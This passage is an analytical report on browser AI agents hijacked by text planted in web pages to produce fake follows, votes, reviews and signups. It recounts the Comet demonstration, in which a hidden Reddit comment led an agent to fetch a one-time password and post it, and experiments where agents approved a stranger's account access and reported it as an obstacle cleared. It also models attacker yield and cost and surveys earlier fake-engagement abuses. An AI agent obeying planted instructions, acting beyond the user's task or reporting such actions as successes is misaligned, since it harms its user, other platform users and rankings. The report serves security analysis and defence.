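# Hijacked AI agents and fake engagement: follows, votes, reviews and signups made through real users' accounts

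## What a hijacked low-stakes action is

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as clicking, posting or calling a service. Some agents work inside a web browser, where they can use the accounts their user is logged in to. An outsider can plant text in a web page that makes such an agent do something its user never asked for. The best-known demonstrations of this weakness target passwords, private mail or money, but an outsider could also use it to get a follow, a vote, a short review or a signup. These are low-stakes actions, meaning that they do almost no harm to the account's owner. They can do more harm to other people, because platforms add them up into engagement signals, the counts and ratings that a platform uses to rank content or that people read as a sign of popularity or quality.

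Browser agents are now ordinary consumer software. OpenAI shut down its AI browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in August 2026 and in October brought the same abilities to an extension for Google Chrome. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* (2026), the extension comes with every ChatGPT plan and, with the right permissions, can act on sites where the user is already signed in, including LinkedIn and Gmail. Its Chrome Web Store page shows about 7 million users, though many of them may never let it do more than read.

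### How a browser agent works

A browser agent runs in a loop. *Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual version in pseudocode. The agent captures the current page, gives the model the user's goal, the history so far and the new page, carries out the action the model returns, adds the page and action to the history, and repeats until the task is done. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes this as aₜ = A(hₜ), where aₜ is the action at step t, A is the agent, and the history hₜ = {x, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ} contains the user's request x, every page o the agent has read and every earlier action. The user wrote x, but strangers may have written much of the rest of the history, and the next action depends on all of it.

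The action is taken under the user's name. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) uses "session" to mean the browser state, including cookies, that identifies a visitor to a site. An agent working in the user's browser sends its requests with the user's cookies, so the site treats them as part of a valid session.

AI browsers and browser assistants differ in how much they can do on a page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven of them early in 2026 in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. All seven could read the personalised version of a page that a logged-in user sees, though Atlas's agent mode could do so only if the user had logged it in. Claude for Chrome would also operate a page on request, while Firefox's AI mode seemed unable to. If an assistant can't operate pages, planted text can make it produce a bad summary but can't make it follow anyone.

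The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops one site's page from reading or operating another's. An agent that reads a page on one site and then acts on a second site lets the first page influence what it does there. Text planted on one platform can therefore make the agent follow an account on another.

### Why page text can work as an instruction

In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. An agent is hijacked while it is carrying out such an instruction, whether for one action or for longer. The *Technical Blog* of NIST, the US standards institute, says agents are vulnerable because developers generally combine trusted instructions and outside data into a single input.

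Telephone engineers once had the same problem. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes a phone network that carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could control the switch. Engineers fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

Nobody has found a way to stop prompt injection inside a language model as reliably as programmers can stop a similar attack on databases. David C makes this comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. Attackers used to slip commands into database queries through web forms, and programmers learned to stop them with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the visitor's input as a command. A language model offers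 no such guarantee, because it predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them. Developers can lower the odds of an injection working by labelling page text as data or training the model to give it less authority, but David C thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever prevent injection completely. OpenAI, despite its commercial interest in a more optimistic answer, conceded in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

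The loop makes matters worse because it shows the model everything on a page just as the model chooses its next action. A single shopping page may combine a seller's listing, customer reviews, advertisements and the platform's own recommendations. Piet and colleagues propose that the agent write a fixed program from the user's request before it reads any page. Planted text could still change a value within the program, such as which product ranks first, but it could not add a follow that wasn't already in the program. Their scheme needs websites to offer well-documented interfaces for software, and most do not.

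Hossen describes the hijacked agent as a confused deputy, a term from the computer scientist Norm Hardy. Hardy's example was a compiler with permission to write to a billing file. A caller without that permission named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler used its own permission on a target the caller chose, and nothing checked whether the permission was meant for that use. A hijacked browser agent similarly uses the authority of the user's session on a target specified by the page.

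Websites' existing defences against forged clicks do not work well against hijacked agents. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the visitor's browser send a request to a second site with the visitor's cookies attached. Sites defend against this by checking that each request came from their own form. In clickjacking, a hostile page loads the genuine site in a frame and disguises one of its buttons so that the visitor presses it unknowingly. Sites defend against this by refusing to load inside another page's frame. A hijacked agent opens the genuine page directly and presses the genuine button, so neither defence stops it.

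### The Comet demonstration

The clearest public example dates from August 2025, when Chaikin and Sahib showed an attack on Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, in *Agentic Browser Security*. A comment under a Reddit post contained instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag. A user opened the post and pressed Comet's button for summarising a page.

After the user pressed the button, Comet passed the page's text to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the agent followed the instructions in the comment with no further input from the user. It read the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and used it to start a login, which made Perplexity send a one-time password. The agent then read the password in Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and replied to the Reddit comment with the address and the password. That was enough for the commenter to take over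 the Perplexity account.

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building its own agent, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw within two days of their report. Its first fix was incomplete. A later fix appeared to work, but testing after publication showed that it was also incomplete. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported related flaws in Comet and a second browser, Fellou, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, and called the problem systemic.

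In the demonstration, the attacker obtained an account through a public reply on Reddit, which only a logged-in account can post. A stranger's comment had made the agent post the reply under its user's name. Upvoting something on the same page would have taken fewer steps.

### One follow, step by step

In an invented example, a hijacked agent steals nothing and only follows a shop. A person with an account on a large marketplace asks their agent to summarise the page for a coffee grinder. One of the page's forty customer comments is by somebody who wants followers for a shop on the same marketplace. Part of that comment is written for software and presents following the shop as part of the task. The agent captures the page, including the comment, and the model's next action is to open the shop. On the following turn, the model's input contains a follow button, and the model returns a click.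 The browser sends the request with the user's cookies. The marketplace records a follow from a real person with years of purchases and raises the shop's follower count by one. The agent then returns to the grinder page and writes an accurate summary, and the user closes the tab.

Hossen's experiments followed nearly this path but ended in a more serious action. Agents were asked only to read a page and summarise the next steps, but in every run without a defence they approved a third party's request for access to the user's account. One agent mentioned the approval in its closing summary as an obstacle it had cleared, so an owner may see such an action reported briefly, as good news.

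The same work counts an action as hijacked if it falls outside the set of actions, each with its target, that the user's task authorises. A request to summarise a page authorises no such actions, so any follow is hijacked, however natural the page made it look. Vaguer requests are harder to judge. A user who tells an agent to finish whatever setup a page lists has delegated a kind of action without choosing its target, and Hossen counts a target that only the page supplied as unauthorised. Someone who asks to enter a prize draw whose rules require a follow has arguably agreed to the follow. Planted text can also alter an action the user did want, for instance by changing a review's star rating. Piet and colleagues exclude from their definition plain false praise that would mislead a human reader just as well, which is an older problem.

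### What each action is worth

Follows, votes, reviews and signups differ in what they signal and the traces they leave. Sites handle them differently, so the table shows the common pattern.

| Action | What others take it to show | What normally makes it costly to fake | What the owner might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Lasting interest in a person, shop or channel | Each follow needs another account that the platform accepts as real | An unfamiliar name in the feed or the list of follows |
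| Vote or like | A judgement that one item is good | One vote per account; some sites discount new accounts | A highlighted button on a page they may never reopen |
| Short review | First-hand experience of a product or place | Plausible text, and on some sites a recorded purchase | Their own name on public text; replies or a notification |
| Signup | Demand for a service, petition or list | A working email address or phone number, often with a code to confirm | A welcome message, then more mail |

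Most of the cost in the third column comes from getting a credible account, which the owner of a hijacked agent already has. Votes seem to suit an attacker best, since they take one click and leave the owner almost nothing to find. Signups are harder because they may need a code from the user's mailbox (the Comet agent fetched one), and entering personal details can trigger a confirmation step, where the agent asks the user to approve an action before taking it. Anthropic requires this step of Claude even on sites the user has chosen to always allow.

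### Where false engagement comes from

Hijacked agents would join three older sources of false engagement. The most familiar is the invented account, which an operator registers by the hundreds or thousands. Each is a sybil, one of many identities that a single party controls and passes off as independent participants. Invented accounts are cheap, but they start with no history and often share equipment or habits that expose them.

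People paid for fake engagement use their own accounts. They know what they are doing and want a fee for each action, and any one of them can tell others about it.

An attacker who steals an account holds its password or a copy of the login, and the account's history is genuine. But the attacker usually connects from an unfamiliar device or place, and the owner may get an alert or find the password changed.

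An attacker who hijacks an agent does not need to take over the account. When the agent runs in the owner's browser, the action comes from the owner's usual device, in a session the owner opened. The account becomes an unwitting sybil, meaning a real person's account that acts for someone else without the owner's knowledge. A stolen account can also be an unwitting sybil, but the attacker has to break into it first. Any of the four sources can be used for astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look like the spontaneous views of many people.

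This convenience comes with less control, because the attacker cannot make other people's agents visit a page. The yield is roughly the number of agents that read the planted text, times the share whose users are logged in to the target platform, times the attack success rate, which in experiments is the share of test runs in which the agent carries out the planted instruction. As a made-up example, if 10,000 agents read a comment in a month, half of them have the right login and 2 per cent of those comply, the shop gains 100 followers. That could lift a new shop above its neighbours but would go unnoticed on a celebrity's page. Because all the follows would go to one account, the platform might detect lockstep behaviour (many accounts acting on the same targets at nearly the same times) if they came close together.

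### Who bears the cost

Wang and colleagues built a test of shopping agents that sorts harms by whether they fall on the user, on sellers or on the platform. They score each run on whether the attack succeeded and whether it disrupted the user's own task. When the attack succeeds and the task still gets done, they call the result "stealthy parasitism". The coffee grinder case is an example. The user gets a good summary, but shoppers see a slightly false follower count, and the marketplace uses that count in its rankings, which moves rival shops down a place.

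Owners checking their own accounts works tolerably well against theft, but less well here because the harm falls mostly on other people. People check bank statements because the missing money is theirs. Few would audit the list of shops they follow, and someone who found a strange name there would probably remove it and assume they had clicked by accident. A review under the owner's name is a partial exception, since it can embarrass them. Otherwise, the owner has little reason to complain and the people harmed cannot see into the account, so detection is left mostly to the platform.

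As of December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a mass campaign of this kind on a mainstream platform for people. This report must therefore rely on partial and indirect evidence to judge whether someone could collect enough of these actions from real accounts to change a platform's rankings or its users' beliefs, and whether the platform could distinguish these actions from ones the account owners chose.

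## Theory: why defences against fake accounts miss real ones

Most research on fake engagement tries to stop one person from posing as many. Much of it builds on a proof in Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. Later researchers have used the pattern of friendships on a network to find fake accounts, or proposed certificates showing that each account belongs to a different person. A hijacked agent acts through an account with real friends and a real owner, so it would pass both kinds of check.

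### Douceur's proof

Douceur distinguishes entities, which are real people or computers, from identities, which are the names they present to others. In Douceur's model, participants exchange messages but can't see one another, and no central authority vouches for anyone. A participant can try to find out whether two identities belong to different entities by testing them directly, or by letting identities it has already accepted vouch for new ones.

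A direct test gives every identity a task that uses up resources, such as a computational puzzle with a time limit. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can solve ρ puzzles in the time allowed and so pass as ρ identities. If the tester doesn't test everyone at once, the attacker can pass as any number of identities by solving the puzzles one after another. Alternatively, a system can accept any identity that q others vouch for, but then q colluding attackers can vouch for as many fakes as they like. And if honest participants run their tests at different times, even a weak attacker can present a different fake identity to each group of q participants, who will then vouch for it.

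Douceur concludes that without a central authority, sybil attacks are possible unless three conditions hold. All participants must have nearly equal resources, they must validate all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required must exceed the number of attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system.

A big platform is a central authority, so it can get around Douceur's proof by asking for a phone number or a passport. But this only secures the one-to-one match between entities and identities that Douceur wanted, and hijacking leaves that match intact. Ten thousand hijacked accounts still belong to ten thousand people. They would all pass a puzzle test, even if the platform tested them simultaneously, because each could use its owner's computer. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that certification works only if the authority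 finds and revokes lost or stolen identities, but a hijacked account is neither lost nor stolen.

### Reading the friendships

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) describes a defence for systems that have no central authority or don't want to ask for documents. It treats accounts as points in a graph and friendships as edges between them. Real people's accounts form an honest region and the attacker's accounts form a sybil region. An attacker can create a million accounts and make them all friends with one another, but has to persuade a real person to become friends with one. Friendships between the two regions are called attack edges, and there are few of them however large the sybil region grows.

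SybilGuard uses random walks to exploit this bottleneck. Each account randomly pairs its incoming edges with outgoing ones in advance, so a walk arriving from a given friend always leaves to the same next friend. Two walks that cross the same edge in the same direction therefore stay together afterwards. To judge a stranger, an account compares its own walks with the stranger's and accepts the stranger if enough of them meet. In a simulated network of a million accounts, each walk is roughly 2,000 steps long, and walks from two honest accounts very probably meet.

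A fake account's walk can enter the honest region only through an attack edge. All walks that use the same attack edge merge there and differ only in how many steps they have left. SybilGuard accepts at most one fake for each possible number of remaining steps, or nearly 2,000 fakes per attack edge.

*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, reduced this to about ten. It replaces the long walk with many short ones and uses only the last edge of each, called its tail. In a network with n honest accounts and m friendships between them, each account makes r = r₀√m walks of length w, where r₀ is a constant and w grows in proportion to log n. An account accepts a stranger if the two have a tail in common.

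A rough calculation shows where the bound comes from. One attack edge lets the attacker claim at most w tails in each of r rounds, or r × w in total. There are 2m possible tails, since a walk can cross each friendship in two directions. The account doing the checking has r tails of its own, so each of the attacker's tails matches one of them with probability of about r/2m. The expected number of matches is therefore

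r × w × r/2m = r₀²w/2,

which grows only as log n, however many fakes the attacker creates. Some of the checking account's own walks may stray into the sybil region, so SybilLimit also caps the number of strangers that any one tail can admit.

The full theorem guarantees, with high probability, that nearly every honest account accepts at most O(log n) sybils per attack edge and accepts nearly all the other honest accounts. It assumes that the position of a walk in the honest region soon becomes nearly independent of its starting point, a property called fast mixing, and that the number of attack edges is small compared with n/log n. Yu and colleagues also prove that no method based on mixing can reduce the number of sybils accepted per attack edge below some constant.

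*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, describes SybilRank, a method for platforms that can see the whole friendship graph. SybilRank first gives "trust" to a few accounts that staff have checked by hand. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. SybilRank stops after about log n rounds, where n is the number of accounts, then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result. Trust moves slowly across the attack edges, which connect real accounts to fake ones, so stopping early leaves most of it with real accounts. In a small example with five real accounts and four fakes, 648 units of trust start on two of the real ones. After four rounds, the real accounts hold 550 units and the fakes 98. If the rounds continued indefinitely, every account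 would end up with 27 units per friend and the ranking would be useless.

If the attack edges fall at random, SybilRank ranks at most O(log n) sybils per attack edge above real accounts. At Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users, about 90 per cent of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious were fake. By comparison, only about 5 per cent of the accounts that Tuenti's staff inspected after user reports were fake.

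### What the bound permits

SybilLimit counts a real user's account as a sybil if an attacker completely controls it, and counts the account's friendships with honest accounts as attack edges. If the account has 20 such friendships and each attack edge admits about ten sybils, it raises the limit on accepted sybils by about 200. An attacker who wants only one vote from the account is well within that limit. In a network of a million accounts, 5,000 such accounts would supply 100,000 attack edges, about the number at which sybils could outnumber honest accounts.

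Hijacking gives an attacker less than complete control, though. The agent clicks once for an outsider and then goes back to work for its owner. The account keeps its friends and stays in the honest region, where the theorem guarantees that nearly all accounts are accepted. The bound limits how many fake accounts are accepted, but not what an accepted account does afterwards.

In the SybilGuard paper, Yu and colleagues write that their defence is weaker against compromised users than against malicious ones, because compromised users already have friends. If an attacker compromises a large fraction of the system, SybilGuard doesn't help at all. They were partly reassured that, while it may be easy to buy control of many infected computers, it is harder to find many that already belong to the system under attack. Planted text weakens this reassurance because an attacker can put it on the target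 platform itself, where any agent that reads it is likely to be logged in.

SybilRank also misses hijacked accounts, and so do the staff who check its results. An inspector at Tuenti compared profile photos with the stated age, read posts and looked through the account's friends. A hijacked account would pass these checks because it belongs to a real person.

Hijacking could also weaken the defence against ordinary fakes. To create an edge, SybilGuard requires friends to exchange a secret key outside the system, for instance by phone, whereas on most social platforms a click is enough. If planted text made an agent accept a friend request from a fake account, that would create an attack edge, and the defence could then accept up to ten or so fakes through it.

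Later systems deal with parts of this problem. *Íntegro* is based on the observation that fakes can befriend many real users with simple social engineering, so attack edges may not be scarce. It predicts which real accounts are likely to be victims and gives their friendships less weight, and it ranked accounts better than SybilRank did at Tuenti. Identifying vulnerable real users is closer to what hijacking calls for, but *Íntegro* does this to rank fakes lower. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, which could detect new fakes in Facebook data after only a few friend requests, partly from how the recipients responded. It is not designed to detect a hijacked account with ten years of history. To find a hijacked action, a platform would have to examine the action itself, as behavioural detection does.

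### One person, one credential

A platform could instead ask for proof that each account belongs to a different human being. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most developed version of this idea. An issuer, perhaps a government, gives each eligible person at most one digital credential, after a check that is partly offline, such as one involving a physical document. The holder can then show a website that they have a valid credential by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The website can tell whether that credential has already been used there without learning who holds it, so it can limit each person to one account or one vote. Neither the issuer nor other websites can trace where the holder has used it.

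Such a limit would be a strong defence against invented accounts. Adler and colleagues cite the nearly 18 million bot-generated comments about net neutrality sent to the US Federal Communications Commission in 2017. If each comment had needed a separate person's credential, whoever sent them would have had to buy, borrow or steal millions of credentials.

The credential would not have shown that the person chose to comment. In the simplest design, a website asks for it when someone opens an account, and later actions depend on the login session, which a hijacked agent uses. The system also checks periodically that the original holder still has the credential. This makes credentials harder to sell or steal, but the user of a hijacked agent would pass every check. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone can open a verified account and hand it to an AI agent, and that the website may struggle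 to tell. They argue that one verified account can do only limited damage without others to amplify it. That reasoning is sound for a single deceiver with a single credential, but it fails if one piece of planted text reaches thousands of people's agents.

Adler and colleagues also propose that agents carry proof that a real person stands behind them, which they hope will help against agents that misrepresent whose goals they serve. A hijacked agent would still carry a valid proof, because its user is a real person. If the website traced the false votes, it might suspend the user, who under the proposal answers for harm the agent does. The privacy protections would also prevent two websites that had each caught the same user's agent misbehaving from using the credential to connect the cases.

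A website could ask for the credential again before every vote and require the holder to approve the vote in person. That would come much closer to proving that the holder chose to cast it. But Adler and colleagues worry that even frequent authentication would frustrate people, and few would go through these steps to like a photograph.

### The confused deputy

In all of these cases the account is genuine and the fault lies in the software acting for its owner. Programmers have called this fault the "confused deputy" since 1988, when Norm Hardy described a compiler that overwrote a billing file. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory because it needed to record usage statistics there, and the billing file was in the same directory.

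Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* traces the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had its own permission to write in the directory and whatever permission its caller lent it, but it could not specify which to use for a given file. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when somebody granted the extra permission. Similarly, an agent that summarises pages can't follow anyone until its maker also lets it click. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission and allowed the write, and a platform that receives a follow from a hijacked agent is in the same position.

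The engineers first added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some of their programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that each identify a file and grant permission to use it. A caller who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a token for the output file, and a caller with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

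This would work for an agent if users always named their targets. Someone who wanted to follow one particular shop could give the agent a token for that follow and nothing else. A comment on the page could mention another shop but couldn't supply the token. But people often make looser requests and let the agent choose the target from what it reads. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, because they draw no firm line between instructions and data, and recommends limiting what they can do. He likes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A stranger who writes a comment can't make a reader's account follow a shop, so an agent reading the comment couldn't do it either. The rule would prevent the hijack, but because strangers write nearly everything on most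 social pages, it would also stop the agent from following anyone there, including people its user had asked it to follow.

### How many actions an attacker could get

The earlier estimate of a shop's false followers multiplied the number of agents reading a comment by the shares that were logged in and obeyed. A fuller model also allows for confirmation steps and for removals by the platform:

distinct false actions = N × e × o × c × s

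N is the number of agents logged in to the target platform over some period, and e is the share of them exposed to the planted text. A share o of the exposed agents obey it. A share c of the actions they attempt get past any confirmation step, either because the agent doesn't ask or because the user approves. The platform leaves a share s of the completed actions in place. The actions are distinct because an account can normally follow a shop only once, so exposing the same agent again adds nothing if it has already complied.

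All the values below are illustrative. Controlled experiments have measured o, with results that vary widely, while e is largely guesswork.

| Factor | Value | Left after this step | What the attacker can change | What a defender can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, agents logged in | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | The choice of platform | Users can keep agents out of their accounts; platforms can restrict agents |
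| e, share exposed | 0.001 | 1,000 | Where the text appears and how many people visit | Platforms can remove or demote planted text |
| o, share that obey | 0.05 | 50 | The wording | Agent makers can train models to resist, or restrict their actions |
| c, share not stopped by confirmation | 0.5 | 25 | The kind of action requested | Agent makers can ask before every follow or vote |
| s, share left standing | 0.8 | 20 | Little, since agents' visits set the timing | Platforms can detect and remove false actions |

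So 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20. A million available accounts produce twenty follows.

An attacker would gain most by getting the text onto pages that many agents read. If one agent in ten were exposed, the yield would rise from 20 follows to 2,000. The other factors have less room to grow. From the same 20 follows, the yield would rise to 25 if the attacker evaded the platform completely, 40 if the attacker got past every confirmation step, and 400 if every exposed agent obeyed.

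Defenders can try to lower any factor. Cutting o from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would reduce the yield from 20 to 2. To get the same result alone, the platform would have to remove 92 per cent of the completed actions instead of 20 per cent, without deleting too many genuine ones. The agent maker seems better placed to reduce the yield, but it is the platform's ranking that is corrupted.

The model treats the factors as fixed, but they may vary. Agents running the same AI model tend to respond alike to the same text, so a real attempt might get almost no follows or several hundred, and an update from the agent maker could end it overnight. Exposure could also grow with each vote if the planted comment asks for votes for itself, because each vote may move it up the page, where more agents read it. With these numbers, one exposed agent in fifty produces a lasting vote, so each vote would have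 to expose more than 50 new agents for the process to keep growing. That seems unlikely for most comments, though perhaps not for one near the top of a popular page.

### Compared with buying accounts

An attacker who wants twenty followers can buy them. Cao and colleagues cite a report of 1.5 million fake or compromised Facebook accounts on sale in February 2010. Adler and colleagues cite a very uncertain estimate that the underground business of registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022.

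An attacker has to pay for every bought account, whereas planted text costs money to write and place but makes further actions nearly free. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a bought account costs $1 and the platform removes half of them, so each lasting follow costs $2. If planting the text costs $100 and yields 20 follows, each follow costs $5, and buying accounts is cheaper. The two methods cost the same per follow at 50 follows, which would take an exposure of 0.0025. At an exposure of 0.01, the text yields 200 follows at 50 cents each.

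The buyer also chooses when the accounts act and can reuse them for other customers until the platform closes them. A hijacker gets only one action per account, and somebody else determines when it happens, but the action comes from an account with a real history.

Better defences against fake accounts, such as friendship graphs and personhood credentials, would change this comparison by making convincing fake accounts more expensive. If credentials raised the price of a usable account from $1 to $20, a lasting bought follow would cost $40 at the same removal rate, while a hijacked follow would still cost $5.

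## Past cases: real accounts made to act without their owners

Long before AI agents existed, outsiders used real people's accounts to gain friends and likes and to create false trends. In some cases they planted code in a page or misdirected a user's click, much as planted text misdirects an agent. In others they had the account's password or access key, sometimes because the owner had given it to them. The best-measured cases involved about a million accounts. Several of the remedies that worked would do little against a hijacked agent.

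### The Samy worm

In October 2005 a teenage MySpace user called Samy hid a small program in his profile. It ran in the browser of anyone who viewed the page while logged in. This technique, called cross-site scripting, works when a site lets users post content without removing all the code in it.

According to Samy's own account, reproduced in lecture slides by Aboukhadijeh, the worm made each visitor send him a friend request and copied itself into the visitor's profile, where it did the same to the next visitor. Nobody had to click anything. Samy had one request an hour after the release and 221 after eight hours. After thirteen hours, according to Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity*, he had more than 2,500 new friends and another 6,400 requests. Over those last five hours, the total doubled about once an hour. By the next day the worm had altered over a million profiles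 on a site with some 32 million users, according to *XSS Worms & Viruses* (2007). MySpace took the site offline to remove it.

The worm was easy to discover because it wrote Samy's name on every profile it reached. Someone who wanted to gain followers unnoticed would have left the name out.

The worm grew by copying itself, which the planted comment in the coffee grinder example does not do. The Comet agent posted a reply on Reddit, so a hijacked agent could in principle post the planted text elsewhere, and the number of infected pages might then grow too. Such text is harder to filter than the worm's code because it may be an ordinary English sentence. Code has a fixed syntax, so a site can strip it out of profiles, although MySpace's filter missed a case.

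### Forged requests

The worm used a second weakness. Nine days after its release, de Vries (2005) pointed out on a web-security mailing list that the friend requests were a case of cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page sends requests with its visitors' cookies. An attacker who relies on forgery alone does not need to plant code on the target site.

In *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*, Zeller and Felten (2008) traced the problem to cookies, which identify a user's browser but do not show that the user meant to make a request. They looked at about ten popular sites and described serious flaws in four. At one of the four, the bank ING Direct, a hostile page could have moved money out of a visitor's account.

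Zeller and Felten's findings on YouTube are closer to fake engagement. An attacker could forge nearly every action a user could take there. Another web page could have subscribed its visitors to a channel, added a video to their favourites or flagged a video as inappropriate. Zeller and Felten noted that enough forged favourites would have put a video on YouTube's public list of top favourites, and that forged flags might have got a rival's video removed. An attacker could also have spread the attack by making visitors share a link to the hostile page with all their contacts. Zeller and Felten showed that these attacks worked and reported them to YouTube, which appears to have fixed the flaws. They did not measure whether anyone had exploited the flaws.

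The proposed fix has two parts. First, a site should never change anything in response to a request to view a page. Second, for requests that do change something, the site generates a random value, stores it in the visitor's cookie and puts it in each form. When a form is submitted, the site checks that the two values match. A hostile page can make the browser send the cookie but can't read it, so it can't put the matching value in a forged form.

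A hijacked agent never has to guess the value, because the form on the genuine page already contains it.

Zeller and Felten also considered a stronger remedy, requiring users to do something software can't fake, such as retyping their password, before every request. They rejected it because it would make sites too tiresome to use. That objection is strongest for small actions, since few people would type a password to like a video. The remedy would also stop many hijacked agents, provided the agent could not enter the password itself.

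### Stolen clicks on the Like button

Over a holiday weekend at the end of May 2010, Facebook users began to see that friends had liked certain links, including one about a girl and a police officer. Each link led to a page that was blank except for an invitation to click to continue. The Register's *'Clickjacking' worm hits hundreds of thousands on Facebook* (2010) reports that a click anywhere on the page made the visitor like the link too. The like then appeared on the visitor's profile and drew in more friends. The technique became known as likejacking.

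Cluley's *Viral clickjacking ‘Like’ worm hits Facebook users* put the number of victims at hundreds of thousands, which is a rough estimate. Cluley's employer, the security firm Sophos, was one of the first to report the attack. As with Samy's worm, the false action was public, so people could find it on their own profiles.

In likejacking, a real person clicked in what iTnews' *Facebook hit by new clickjacking attack* describes as the user's active Facebook session, but was deceived about what they were clicking. The usual defence against clickjacking is for a site to refuse to load inside another site's frame. This did not work for the Like button because Facebook had designed it to appear on other sites. Willison (2010), in *“Likejacking” Takes Off on Facebook*, could not think of a way to support such a button without leaving it open to the trick.

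Facebook later began asking users to confirm a like when it found the surrounding page suspicious. That works against a stolen click, because the person sees the question and knows they never meant to like anything. A hijacked agent, however, might press the confirm button too. Hossen's agents approved a stranger's request for account access while summarising a page, which suggests that an on-screen question offers little protection when the agent answers it. The question would have to reach the user some other way.

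### Accounts pooled to trade likes

From about the mid-2010s, Facebook users could get free likes by letting a website use their account to like other people's posts. In *Measuring and Mitigating OAuth Access Token Abuse by Collusion Networks*, Farooqi and colleagues (2017) studied these sites, which they called collusion networks.

The networks depended on access tokens. When a Facebook user lets an outside app use their account, Facebook issues the app a token, a string of characters it uses in place of a password. Many popular apps had weak security settings, so Facebook would accept their tokens from anyone who held them. A new member would authorise one of these apps, such as Apple's iMovie, and give the token to the network, which then sent likes to Facebook in the member's name. More than half of the 100 leading third-party apps had this weakness, according to Voelker's *Fake 'Likes'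 and Targeting Collusion Networks*, a commentary published with a later version of the study.

Farooqi's team joined the networks using honeypots, which are accounts set up as bait, then asked for likes and recorded which accounts delivered them. This revealed over a million accounts. Voelker puts the number of networks at "more than 20", while Weise (2017) reports more than 50 sites and adds that they made money from advertising and premium plans. CBS News' *Collusion Networks Generate 100 Million Fake 'Likes' On Facebook* reports at least 100 million likes and comments in total, some of them from fake accounts. If the totals for accounts and actions are about right, an average account performed about a hundred actions, perhaps over many months.

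The researchers told Facebook about the networks in May 2016 and then worked with it to test countermeasures on them while they were live. Facebook could not close the members' accounts, because they belonged to real people it wanted to keep. It also could not shut down the apps, which had millions of honest users. Changing how apps logged in would have inconvenienced every developer who relied on the easy login method.

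The first countermeasures targeted the tokens. Facebook reduced the number of actions per day that it would accept from an account using an abused token, and even cancelled every newly identified token each day. Voelker reports that the networks adapted to all of these measures and kept operating. The number of tokens they held probably helped. For example, a network with 100,000 tokens (an invented figure) can deliver 100,000 likes a day while using each account only once, which stays within any daily limit.

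The networks' members lived in many places, but their likes reached Facebook from the networks' own machines. So Facebook began to restrict likes by IP address, the number that identifies a machine's connection, and by autonomous system, a large block of addresses under one operator. This disrupted nearly all of the networks' activity.

In September 2017 Facebook told CBS News that it had dealt with the activity and no longer saw it, but the fix may not have lasted. CBS News then enrolled a new fake account in a network, again through iMovie, and within minutes two of the account's posts had dozens of likes. Farooqi (2021), in *A measurement-driven approach towards understanding and detecting abuse of third-party apps*, later estimated that such abuse had produced hundreds of millions of fake likes that Facebook had failed to detect.

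Facebook succeeded by finding the few machines behind a million accounts. That approach would be harder to use against agents hijacked in their owners' browsers, because the actions of ten thousand agents would come from ten thousand homes and offices. Some agents run on their maker's servers instead. A platform could block those servers' addresses, but that would also block everyone who used the same agent honestly.

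The members had agreed to much of this. Voelker calls them "knowingly and entirely complicit", and they did get likes in return. In Rest of World's *I saw millions compromise their Facebook accounts to fuel fake engagement*, the former Facebook employee Sophie Zhang describes "autolikers" that took over their users' accounts and sold likes and comments from them in bulk while the owners kept using the accounts. In a passage that Willison quotes, Zhang calls this self-compromise possibly the largest single source of inauthentic activity on Facebook at the time, and says the company was unwilling to disable real users' accounts over it. Proofpoint's *Facebook spam botnet trades account access for likes* describes a network whose members' accounts left tens of thousands of comments on one media company's page. Members who joined to get likes had hardly agreed to that, although the posts did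 appear in their activity logs.

### Fake trends in Turkey

Twitter's trends list showed which words and hashtags were popular at the moment. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) found in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* that attackers in Turkey were putting words and hashtags of their choice on the list, partly by using accounts that their owners still used every day.

Twitter updated its list of trends every five minutes by counting recent tweets, without checking whether those tweets still existed. An attacker could therefore make a slogan trend by having several hundred accounts post it together and delete the tweets minutes later. Anyone who clicked on the trend found an empty page, which clients liked because they could fill it themselves.

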